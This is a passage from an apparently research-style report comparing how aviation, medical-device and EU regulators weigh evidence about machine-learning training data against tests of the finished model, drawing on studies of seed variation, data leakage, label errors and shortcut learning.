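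The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, would have authorities focus even less on training. The AIA's *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* asks them to judge machine learning by its role in the overall system "rather than by regulating the model itself". It also says that learned components should not face stricter safety requirements than conventional ones with the same risk. That is a fair rule for how safe a component must be, but it doesn't settle what evidence the authority needs. A landing-gear warning and a runway detector might have the same permitted failure rate, yet engineers can trace only the warning to written requirements.

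Those who want training certified too accept that a model's safety depends only on its weights and surroundings, but reply that an authority needs to know how the model was developed to judge that safety. An assessor can conclude little from a test score without knowing how the developers chose the test images and whether they had used them before.

The FAA seems to accept this. At the same workshop, Pham said that complete data are important for a reliable model, that too many examples of one condition can shift its behaviour, and that developers must protect their data for future audits. An FAA research plan lists the lack of assurance requirements for data-driven learning as a gap in current practice. The agency also supports the work on ED-324, and its roadmap includes research comparing training methods. In the FAA-sponsored runway-alignment study, Paul and colleagues made the training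 process part of their argument for correctness. So the FAA and EASA disagree more about emphasis than about whether data matter.

Judging only the finished product would also depart further from aviation practice than learning assurance does. DO-178C is itself a process standard, and *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) says that applicants with learned components must still comply with software development assurance at every level, from the single item to the aircraft. Anyone who wants to exempt training from process requirements has to explain why it should be less constrained than ordinary programming.

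### The cruising-altitude network

The FAA has tested its approach on Recommended Cruise Level, a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function has assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel the company mainly wanted to test the path to certification, not add a new capability.

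When existing guidance doesn't cover a new technology, the FAA and the applicant can use an issue paper to settle how to show compliance for that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins began with a white paper in three parts. One gave the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. Another described the datasets, how Collins had collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including the tools and the choice of parameters. The last contained test results for accuracy, reliability and the requirements of the advisory function.

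Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. It ended with an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, which sets out a means of compliance for this network under several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was only a small part of a larger piece of software.

In Ford's account, Collins judges each feature by what it does and how it affects the safety of the system, whatever the technology behind it. The white paper didn't fully follow this approach, since it gave the FAA a good deal of information about data and training. The agency might have accepted an application without those chapters, as Bezzecchi and colleagues don't say how much of the material it demanded or how it used it. Describing a dataset is also much less work than showing that it meets a list of objectives.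 Still, the most prominent American example can't serve as a precedent for certifying a model whose training the authority knows nothing about.

The case also suits the finished-model view about as well as any could. Engineers can use a conventional algorithm to compute the right altitude for as many inputs as they like and compare it with the network's output. A bad suggestion has only minor safety consequences. The issue paper establishes how to show compliance, which is one step short of approving a product.

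Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, who sat on the same panel as Ford, emphasized training data instead. He said that companies must prove that their data fully represent operating conditions, including weather, lighting and geometry. Joby uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. The two engineers probably differ more because of their products than because of regulatory philosophy, since Collins can compare its network with an algorithm, whereas Joby has no formula for identifying an obstacle on a taxiway.

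### Training as a tool

A more technical argument starts from aviation's rules for software tools, which are set out in DO-178C and a companion standard on how to qualify tools, DO-330. Under DO-178C, an applicant must qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires, and only if nobody verifies the tool's output. Manufacturers test a compiler's output anyway, so they rarely qualify the compiler.

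Training software can likewise be seen as a tool whose output is a file of weights. If engineers verify the weights, they don't need to trust the software that produced them. EASA already accepts this argument for the training environment, and supporters of certifying only the finished model would extend the exemption to the entire learning phase.

Pham's division of responsibility fits this idea. Makers of training software are responsible for learning assurance, model developers for the model's behaviour, implementation engineers for the final software, and the applicant for the safety of the aircraft. EASA uses "learning assurance" much more broadly, to mean the search for errors in the whole data-driven process, so the two authorities could easily misunderstand each other.

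The argument depends on the output being fully verified. In a compiled program, coverage measurements tend to reveal code that nobody asked for, but Cofer notes that on a neural network they can't detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. Tests of a runway detector therefore give a statistical limit on its error rate under the tested conditions, which is well short of full verification.

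Engineers can come much closer with the small ACAS Xu networks, because they have a table of correct advisories and can use a verifier to check the space between its entries. The same may be true of the cruising-altitude network. The tool argument works for these components, so an authority has little reason to ask how their training went.

Another problem with extending the exemption is that a dataset isn't a tool. If training software corresponds to the compiler, the data correspond to the source code. From level C upwards, DO-178C requires developers to review the source code even though they also test the compiled program, and the compiler's exemption has never changed that. Training software that works perfectly will fit the model to whatever labels it receives, including labels that mark roads as runways. Qualifying the software would not fix those labels, and exempting it doesn't justify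 leaving them unchecked.

### Runway signs under the existing standard

The FAA holds that existing methods should be used as far as possible. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried to meet the objectives of DO-178C for a learned component without any new standard. They applied a workflow they had proposed in 2021 for low-criticality systems to a hypothetical detector of airport signs.

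A camera on the aircraft films the taxiway, and a neural network finds signs in the image and sorts them into red ones, which give mandatory instructions, and yellow ones, which give information. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads them. The network's level would depend on its use. It would be level D if it had signs read aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway, level C if it triggered the brakes when the pilot ignored a warning about a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A on an autonomous aircraft that steers by the signs.

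The researchers wrote requirements for the network, including the size of the signs in pixels, a time limit of 100 milliseconds per image and a detection rate above 95%. They generated 500 images of four American airports in a flight simulator and used 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. Another 50 images came from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network correctly detected more than 99% of the signs in the simulated and real test images combined.

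Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a component like this can meet all the necessary objectives at level D. They left out steps that don't change with machine learning, such as planning and installation on the aircraft's computer. Level D also omits structural coverage and detailed design requirements, which suit networks worst.

This supports the FAA's preference for existing methods at low levels, but it does not support ignoring the data. Under DO-178C, software requirements must be accurate, consistent and traceable. The researchers couldn't define what a sign looks like in words alone, so they counted the training images as part of the requirements. Reviewers checked the images for accuracy and consistency and traced them to the network's written requirements. An assessor applying DO-178C in this way would have to examine the training data even at the lowest level that has any effect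 on safety.

The study also shows by accident why an assessor might want to examine the training. At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The researchers examined the failures, corrected errors in the simulated data, added images and retrained the network until the test score was high enough. This is a sensible way to improve a network, but it means the test set no longer gives an independent measure of performance. The researchers also shuffled the simulated images at random, so views of the same sign from nearby positions could end up in both the training and the test set. The 99% is therefore probably too high. These problems can be seen in the researchers' account of the training, but an assessor who received only the frozen model and the score would have no way of knowing about them.

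The real images are too few to show that the model meets the requirement, which allows an error rate of no more than 5%. Even with no mistakes, 50 independent images would rule out only error rates above about 6% at 95% confidence. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept and didn't attempt exhaustive testing, which is reasonable for a research project.

From level C upwards, they found gaps that the existing standard can't close, and they are evaluating four ways to make up for them:

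- two or more dissimilar networks, so that each needs only level D
- new measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a network's nodes
- large numbers of randomly generated taxiing scenarios
- a monitor that reacts when nodes leave the range of values recorded on normal images

All four examine or protect the finished model, and none adds requirements on training. However, the first would help little if the networks learned from similar images and failed on the same signs. To judge this risk, the assessor would have to compare the training sets.

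### What a good process guarantees

Some also object to learning assurance itself, because a developer can follow every step of a good process and still end up with a bad model. They argue that the authority should therefore look at the model.

The link between process and safety is unmeasured even for ordinary software. DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, but nobody knows how much the extra 45 reduce the failure rate. The standard states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Redman and colleagues describe the connection as an assumption, and Holloway concedes that nobody has proved the current methods sufficient. Decades of experience with conventional programs haven't produced a figure, so EASA's new objectives for data and training are unlikely to have one soon.

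Machine learning further weakens the link between how a component is made and how it performs. Training usually starts from random weights, so ten runs on the same data with the same settings produce ten different networks. Suppose nine handle dusk landings and the tenth does not. The records of the ten runs would differ only in the random starting point, so an engineer could not identify the bad network by reviewing the process, but could find it quickly by testing all ten at dusk.

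This objection rules out relying on process alone, which nobody proposes. EASA and ED-324 both require applicants to verify the trained model. The standard's committee also shows limited faith in its own process. SAE International and EUROCAE say the restriction to level C and below guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. They defend the process on the grounds that its objectives limit development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the number of objectives an applicant must meet depends on the effect on safety.

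Nobody has measured how strongly the FAA's six characteristics predict accidents either, so the lack of measurement also counts against the alternative. At low levels, supporters of the finished-model view can point to tests on fresh random samples, which measure the failure rate directly. At levels A and B, such tests are impractical before approval, so both sides rely on evidence whose predictive value nobody has measured. An authority would take a considerable risk by giving up one of the few kinds of evidence available at those levels.

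### Models trained by someone else

Developers of image networks often download a network that someone else has trained on more than a million photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and continue training it on their own images. The downloaded network already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so it needs fewer pictures of runways than one trained from scratch.

The publisher of a downloadable network provides the weights and perhaps a description of the data. It normally can't provide the instructions to the labellers, the results of rechecks or a log of every training run, and it has no obligation to an aircraft manufacturer. EASA wants applicants to document the whole path from raw data to the installed model. Read strictly, this rules out downloaded networks. A manufacturer would then have to train a network only on its own, smaller collection of data, and the result might be worse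 at recognising runways, so the rule could reduce safety.

This is the most practical of the arguments. It is stronger for pre-trained models than for open-source training software, because the rules on tools already cover that software. An authority that judged only the finished model would treat a downloaded network and one trained in-house alike, and approve whichever performed better.

A manufacturer faces a similar problem when it wants to reuse conventional aviation software with incomplete records. DO-178C lets applicants reconstruct missing design documents from the code or propose service history as evidence. Neither solution works well for machine-learning components. An engineer can read a program and write down what it does, but she can't recover a million photographs and their labels from a file of weights. Service history is also of limited use, because further training changes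 the weights and the history applies only to the old ones.

An authority could compromise by treating the downloaded weights as a starting point for training, like random initial weights, whose history no assessor asks for. The manufacturer would document everything it did after the download, including its own images, labels and tests. But unlike random weights, downloaded weights already contain learned behaviour. Developers often keep the early layers as they are and train only the last few, in which case most of the weights in the aircraft come from training that nobody at the company has seen.

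Without training records, testers would need to take extra care that the test images were not in the training data. If a publisher had trained its network on frames from public videos, for example, those frames might have included the 50 YouTube images in the runway-sign study. Images recorded after the network was downloaded would avoid this problem. Missing records therefore make independent testing more important, and an authority could reasonably accept better tests in place of the records at levels C and D.

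### When a proof can replace the records

Delseny and colleagues suggested that a formal proof about a finished model might allow looser requirements on its training. A theorem about a set of weights is true however the weights were produced, so this is the only argument that can make the learning phase irrelevant rather than just less important.

The redesigned ACAS Xu comes closest to a system that can be certified without examining its training. Its designers checked every box of encounters with verifiers and used the safety net for the boxes that failed. The check would be just as valid if they had chosen the weights at random, although far more boxes would have failed. An assessor who accepts the tables, the verifiers and the analysed range of encounters therefore has no need to examine the training.

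Researchers used a verifier to find violations in the Boeing collision-avoidance network, and those violations alone would have been reason enough to reject it. They needed to know about the training simulations only to explain the failures and work out how to repair them.

A proof about the finished model reduces the need for evidence about training only for the property it proves. If a verifier shows that a collision-avoidance network obeys one rule, the assessor no longer needs to ask whether the training data contained enough examples of that rule, but must still ask about every other situation. For the runway detector, engineers might prove that its answer remains stable under small changes to each of 10,000 test images. The assessor would then have less need to see records of any training to resist such changes. The engineers would still have to show that people labelled the images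 correctly and that the images cover dusk, rain and pale concrete, since both are assumptions of the proof.

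## Which faults of training escape an examination of the finished model?

Training records help an authority only if they reveal faults it would miss if it examined only the finished model. Researchers have measured several such faults, mostly in medical imaging and on public photo collections, because aviation has no approved machine-learning products to study. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and newer studies mostly confirm their results.

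### Models that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested what happens when developers change the seed and nothing else. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times, varying only the seed and the way they set the initial weights. They then ran "stress tests" on all the copies, using images that differ from the training data in a particular way.

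| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |
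| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

On ordinary images, the copies of each network score about the same. On pixelated images, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the 50 ResNet-50 copies would typically get about 25% right and the worst about 14%. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call it underspecification when the training data and the usual test leave open several equally good solutions, and chance decides which one the developers get. They illustrate it with a model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show growth of 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit perfectly, so the early data can't show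 which pair is right. But with the first pair, the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 4.5%.

The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten copies that differed only in their random initial weights for the last stage of training varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain the difference. Copies of a runway detector could likewise vary more in performance if an airline replaced the camera they use.

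Training records can't identify the weak copy, so engineers have to stress-test the exact model that will fly. This also weakens the case for testing a retrained detector less thoroughly on the grounds that the same process produced its predecessor. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to an individual model, not to the method that produced it.

Random variation also affects claims that one training method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected studies of medical images in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. They simulated a standard deviation of 1 point and found that developers need an advantage of more than 3 points to be confident that their method is better. The estimates come from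 small datasets, and the researchers expect less overall variation on larger ones. An assessor who only wants to know which of two frozen models is better can ignore the variation between seeds and compare them on the same large test set.

### Test data that overlap with training data

Leakage occurs when information that a model won't have in service raises its test score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports that leakage affected 329 papers in 17 scientific fields. The peer-reviewed version from 2023 reduced the count to 294 papers, but by May 2024 their project page listed 648 papers in 30 fields. They describe this kind of count as a lower bound because most reviewers look only at what a paper reports, not at its code and data.

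Leakage can happen when researchers fail to separate training and test data, or give the model a feature that reveals the answer. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking medicine for it. Leakage can also happen when the test examples come from the same people as the training examples, or from the wrong period.

Written descriptions of training often don't reveal leakage. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a case study on predicting civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers that came with complete code and data. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed machine learning beat an older statistical method. One of these papers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage largely disappeared. They say nobody could have found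 any of these errors by reading the papers. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer study published in *Nature* was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered its leakage.

Recent studies of brain scans show how much leakage can affect a test score. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained four types of network on 3,064 images from 233 recorded patients. They trained each type twice, once with all of a patient's images in the same set and once with the images split individually. Splitting by image raised the accuracy, averaged over the three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For ResNet-50 it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, so the apparent error rate fell by more than two thirds. The network's confidence also appeared more reliable than it was for new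 patients, which would matter to engineers who use that confidence to trigger a fallback.

The collection contained no exact duplicates, so removing identical images would not have helped. The researchers also held the test images fixed and replaced only some training images. The estimates were still in the same direction, but only one of five planned tests gave a statistically clear result, so there is some doubt about how much of the difference comes from patient overlap.

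*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) is probably consistent with these results, though it seems at first to contradict them. In the most widely used public collection of brain scans, 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical twin in the training set, and removing them changed the accuracy by less than one point on average. But 95.5% of the test images that the researchers could trace came from a patient who also appeared in the training set, so accuracy on most of the remaining images was probably inflated too.

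*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports this problem in its own work on brain scans. It first estimated the effect of leakage at less than half a point, by comparing leaked with clean test images. It later withdrew that estimate because the two groups of images came from different sources and the search for duplicates had been incomplete. Retraining the models on a clean split mostly lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Accuracy hardly changed on average for the 750 images with no link to the training set, which makes leakage a convincing explanation for the drop on the other images.

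The effect can be much larger. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment in which accuracy on the same dataset was 94% when researchers split it by image and 66% when they split it by person. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* reports a median best accuracy of 97% for methods with leakage and 86% for those without. That comparison is weaker, because the methods may also differ in other ways.

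An assessor cannot detect leakage from the weights or the test score, but could find most overlaps between the training and test data from a list of the patient or flight behind each image. To find the mistake with the missing values, the assessor would also need the code that prepared the data. The alternative is to test the model on a fresh random sample, as Nessler and colleagues propose. That test would be valid even if it included approaches to airports in the training set, as long as those airports were no more common in the test than in service.

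### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten public datasets of images, text and sound. They used a program to flag examples whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions, then had paid reviewers judge flagged examples, with five reviewers per example. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick drawings.

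The reviewers agreed on a corrected label for 1,428 ImageNet images. Of 34 classifiers, the one that scored best on these images under the original labels came 29th under the corrected ones, and the one that scored worst came first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn systematic labelling mistakes better than small ones do. However, they used a ResNet-50 to flag the labels and propose the corrections, which probably favoured that network and related ones. The ranking over the whole corrected test set hardly changed.

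A record of the labelling instructions may expose a mistake that runs through both training and test data, and sometimes a warning already exists. Vangala and colleagues note that, according to the description of one public collection of brain scans, another collection contains wrongly categorised tumours of one type. The person who compiled the first collection therefore took the test images for that type from a different source. But such documentation helps only if researchers read it, and they have used both collections.

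The more dependable remedy is to correct the test labels, or to obtain them from a separate source, such as precise position data for a runway. Northcutt and colleagues recommend spending effort on high-quality test labels even when the budget allows only lower-quality training labels. With accurate test labels, an assessor can measure the harm done by wrong training labels without finding each one.

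### Learning the camera instead of the object

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but doesn't reliably do so in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that depended strongly on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanners, imaging procedures and hospital routines among other possible sources of shortcuts.

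Suppose the developers of a runway detector collect 5,000 images with a runway and 5,000 without. They take 4,900 of the runway images with camera A and the other 100 with camera B, and do the reverse for the images without a runway. A network that only recognises the camera will be right on 98% of the images, and it will also score about 98% on a random test set from the same collection. If the developers break the results down by camera and label, they will find that the network fails on every runway image from camera B and every image without a runway from camera A. But if they had used camera A for every runway image and camera B for all the others, no test on their images could show whether the network recognises runways or cameras.

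Vangala and colleagues found a similar problem in the brain scans, whose compiler had merged three sources with different proportions of healthy and sick patients. In a check that takes only minutes, they trained a simple program on properties of the image files, such as size and compression settings, but not on the anatomy. It separated scans with and without tumours with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of 95.9%, about as well as some of the neural networks. An image's source was therefore nearly enough to predict whether it showed a tumour. The networks never received the file properties, so this result doesn't show that they used a shortcut.

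Whether a model uses an available shortcut can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models that differed only in their random seeds and had them work out which person a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but they varied considerably in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. Models that shared the same first stage of training tended to rely on these stereotypes to a similar degree. A manufacturer that builds on a downloaded network may therefore inherit its shortcuts, with no sign of them in the manufacturer's own records.

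Several methods examine the finished model for shortcuts. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) compares the features a network uses for a diagnosis with those that identify, for example, the scanner. This comparison is needed because a network can contain information about the scanner without using it. With *RoentMod* (2025), researchers edited chest X-rays, observed how models' answers changed, and found signs that leading diagnostic models rely on shortcuts. Both methods require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first, and a table of where the images came from is a good way to identify which shortcuts to suspect.

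Deliberate tampering is a separate concern, because theory indicates that nobody can efficiently find some planted faults by inspecting the finished model.

### What tests and records miss

Supporters of certifying only the finished model can reply that better tests would catch many of these faults. Stress tests expose differences between models trained from different random seeds, which training records can't do. Edited images can expose shortcuts, and fresh test data with correct labels keep leakage and labelling errors from distorting the score. An assessor who collects the data independently doesn't have to trust the applicant's account of the training.

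Stress tests cover only the conditions someone has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues found little relation between the ResNet-50 copies' scores on different kinds of damaged images, so a model that does well on blurred images may still do poorly on low-contrast ones. Repeating a test at another site has the same limit. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, cites the advice to validate a model locally wherever it will be used, because one successful external test doesn't show that it will work everywhere.

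Audits of data can also miss faults or report false ones. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine ImageNet images that their program had not flagged as mislabeled, and found that about 16% of those labels were wrong. The true share of wrong labels was therefore close to 20%, not the 6% they had first found. Vangala and colleagues tried a common method of finding duplicates on chest X-rays in which their other checks had found none, and it flagged 93% of the test images.

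A record may also be incomplete. Li and Oluwadare split their data by patient number, but 42 of the 233 numbers differed from another only in the letters at the end. The dataset's creator advised treating these as different patients, but the original hospital records were not available to confirm it. If some were the same patient, even this careful split may have put one patient's data in both the training and test sets.

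Some records may be false, and an assessor may not be able to tell. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in an information sheet explaining why their results are free of leakage. They admit that this can't prevent false claims, and that checking a sheet requires rerunning the analysis. Rerunning the training isn't conclusive. Li and Oluwadare warn that their own computers may not produce exactly the same result twice. An assessor who gets a similar network has shown that the recorded process could have produced such a model, but not that it produced the one submitted.

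*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, but it relied on what each study reported. The civil-war papers did not report their own faults, so these ratings should be treated with caution. For the same reason, an authority should ask for the data lists and preparation code as well as the applicant's description of them.

### Which evidence each fault requires

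The faults can be sorted by the evidence most likely to expose them:

| Fault | What exposes it | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between seeds | Stress tests of the exact model | Neither data nor training records |
| Overlapping patients, flights or images | The origin of every training and test image | Data |
| Test data used in preparation or model selection | Preparation code and a log of every model tried | Training |
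| Wrong labels | Expert rechecks, or labels from a separate source | Data, especially the test data |
| Shortcuts | The origin of the images, then tests that separate the shortcut from the object | Data and the finished model |
| Deliberate tampering | Control over who can change the data, software and weights | Data and training |

Most of the records in the table concern data, so the experiments make a stronger case for including data in certification than for detailed rules on how to train. For accidental faults, an authority needs the training log mainly to check whether the developers used the test data before the final test. This matters much less if the assessor collects a new test set after the model is frozen.

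A new test set can replace the training records only if it is large and varied enough for the required safety level. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers often look for leakage by deploying a model on a small scale, which works when a rough estimate of performance is enough. That may be acceptable for a system that marks the runway for a pilot who can ignore it. For an automatic landing in fog, a small trial would probably include too few of the rare conditions in which a shortcut learned by the model fails, so the assessor would still need to know where the training images came from.

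## How do medicine, cars, railways and EU law treat the learning phase?

Aviation authorities are still working out how much they need to know about a component's training. Other fields have already drawn lines of their own:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Assessor | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Test results, descriptions of data and training, and any plan for later changes | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No new application if the change follows an approved plan, but usually one if it doesn't |
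| EU AI Act, for products such as medical devices | The developer's quality management, documents and datasets, and the model's internals as a last resort | A notified body, meaning a testing organisation authorised by an EU country | The product's own law decides whether the notified body must review the change |
| Cars in Europe | The type of vehicle and the manufacturer's procedure for updates | A national approval authority | The manufacturer checks whether the approval still holds and, if not, applies for an extension |
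| European railways | The system, its safety case and the development of its software | An independent assessor | Engineers analyse and test the changed software again |
| French certificate for AI processes | The developer's procedures | The metrology laboratory LNE | Nothing, as long as the developer follows the procedures |

### Approving a retraining procedure in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Developers of a learned component may want to retrain it every few months as they collect more data, and each retrained version could need its own application.

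A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device, in its application for that device. The FDA reviews the plan and the device together, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts.

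One device with such a plan estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the program selects suitable clips from an ultrasound examination, estimates the fraction and displays the expected error. The clinician can edit or reject the estimate.

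The FDA had already cleared this software when its maker, Caption Health, applied in September 2022 to add a plan. The company changed nothing else and submitted no new performance tests. The FDA agreed in February 2023, and so approved future versions before anyone had trained them.

**The description of modifications** lists what may change. Caption Health's plan has four entries: training on additional data, using additional ultrasound views, improving how the software implements its algorithms, and making those algorithms faster. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so Caption Health couldn't use its plan to make the program detect faulty heart valves.

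**The modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The FDA expects it to cover four subjects:

- *Data management*: how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people training the model. The test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.
- *Retraining*: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the images that hospitals produce.
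- *Performance evaluation*: the tests, the statistical methods and the limits that a new version must meet.
- *Updates*: how the new version will reach users, and how they will learn what has changed.

For the heart software, the main measure of performance is the root mean square deviation from the values that expert cardiologists obtained:

RMSD = √( (1/n) · Σ (eᵢ − rᵢ)² ),

where eᵢ is the program's estimate for patient i and rᵢ the experts' value. On 186 patients from three hospitals, the RMSD of the version already on the market was 7.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6 to 7.7. If the experts measure 50%, the program's estimate will be between about 43% and 57% roughly two times in three. Under the plan, a new version that combines several views may have an RMSD of up to 9.2 points.

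On its own, this limit would allow a retrained version to be clearly worse than the one it replaces. The FDA's guidance addresses this by recommending that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. The public summary of Caption Health's plan doesn't list such a comparison among the key criteria, although it says there are other criteria.

The plan also requires part of each test set to be new and limits how many times the company may use a set for the same purpose. These rules make it harder for developers to try many variants on the same images and report the best score. The public summary omits the required share of new data and the number of permitted uses, so outsiders can't judge how strict the rules are.

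**The impact assessment** sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests in the protocol control the risks. Suppose most of the additional training images come from one make of scanner. The network might improve on that make and get worse on others, so the manufacturer would need separate test results for each make.

The original test was too small to show whether the network works on each scanner model. Of the 186 patients, 90 were examined with the same model, while one other model was used for only four patients and another for only two. The FDA's summary reports no statistically significant differences between scanners, but this is reassuring only for the common models, because a test on two patients could hardly reveal that the network fails on a particular scanner.

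If a retrained version misses its limits, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for instance because a test file was corrupted. This exception is sensible, but a manufacturer can get extra attempts by looking hard enough for such causes.

If a significant change to a device departs from the plan, the device will probably need a new application, and the FDA can seize devices or ask a court to stop their sale.

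The FDA is more open than the aviation authorities to models that keep learning in service. It will consider plans for automatic updates, versions adapted to individual hospitals and continuous changes, although it expects these to be more complicated to review. Caption Health chose the simpler option. It freezes each version before release and intends to use the same one throughout the United States.

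In June 2026, the FDA turned the conditions for this device into a rule for devices of the same type. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires a detailed description of the training data, including how people annotated them and which important groups of patients they contain. The test data must be independent of the training data and include enough cases from each important group. The manufacturer must also document its planned changes and how it will develop and test them.

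When the FDA approves changes in advance, the future model doesn't exist yet, so the FDA has to examine the procedure that will produce it. The procedure still ends with a test of the finished model, and a version that fails may not go on sale, however carefully the company trained it. The main weakness is that the manufacturer runs this test itself and the FDA doesn't normally see the result before release.

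### The attempt to approve developers

Before it issued this guidance, the FDA had tried to speed up the review of medical software by assessing the companies that write it. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) describes the experiment, which began in 2017 with nine companies and covered software with or without machine learning. The FDA planned to appraise a developer's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", give its products a shorter review, and then monitor their performance in use.

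FDA staff appraised a company by talking to its engineers and managers and looking at the indicators it used to monitor its own work. They collected 250 of these indicators and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, data quality and the withdrawal of faulty releases. The FDA learned more from indicators that showed how well a process worked over time than from the written procedures.

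The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 after concluding that the approach was not practical under its existing powers. It couldn't make participants provide more information than the law already required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare. It could formally apply the approach only to new types of device, and the nine participants had few of those. Any special conditions for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies that the FDA had never appraised.

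The FDA also found that appraising the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for higher-risk and novel ones. Even for low-risk devices, it needed more work before it could identify any that it could accept based on an appraisal alone.

The FDA's pilot assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe software. Its final report doesn't compare devices from companies with better and worse appraisals, so it doesn't show that good developers make unsafe products. The FDA still thinks appraisals could shorten individual reviews if Congress changed the law.

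A manufacturer's record still matters under a change control plan, because the FDA can refuse a plan if the manufacturer's failure to follow quality management rules could seriously endanger health. This is reasonable, since the manufacturer will test its own new versions.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the training data of systems it classifies as high-risk, as well as for the finished systems.

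Article 10 requires developers to address where their data come from, how people label and clean them, possible biases, and gaps. The training, validation and test sets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, keeps these criteria. For high-risk systems that don't involve training, the criteria apply only to the test data.

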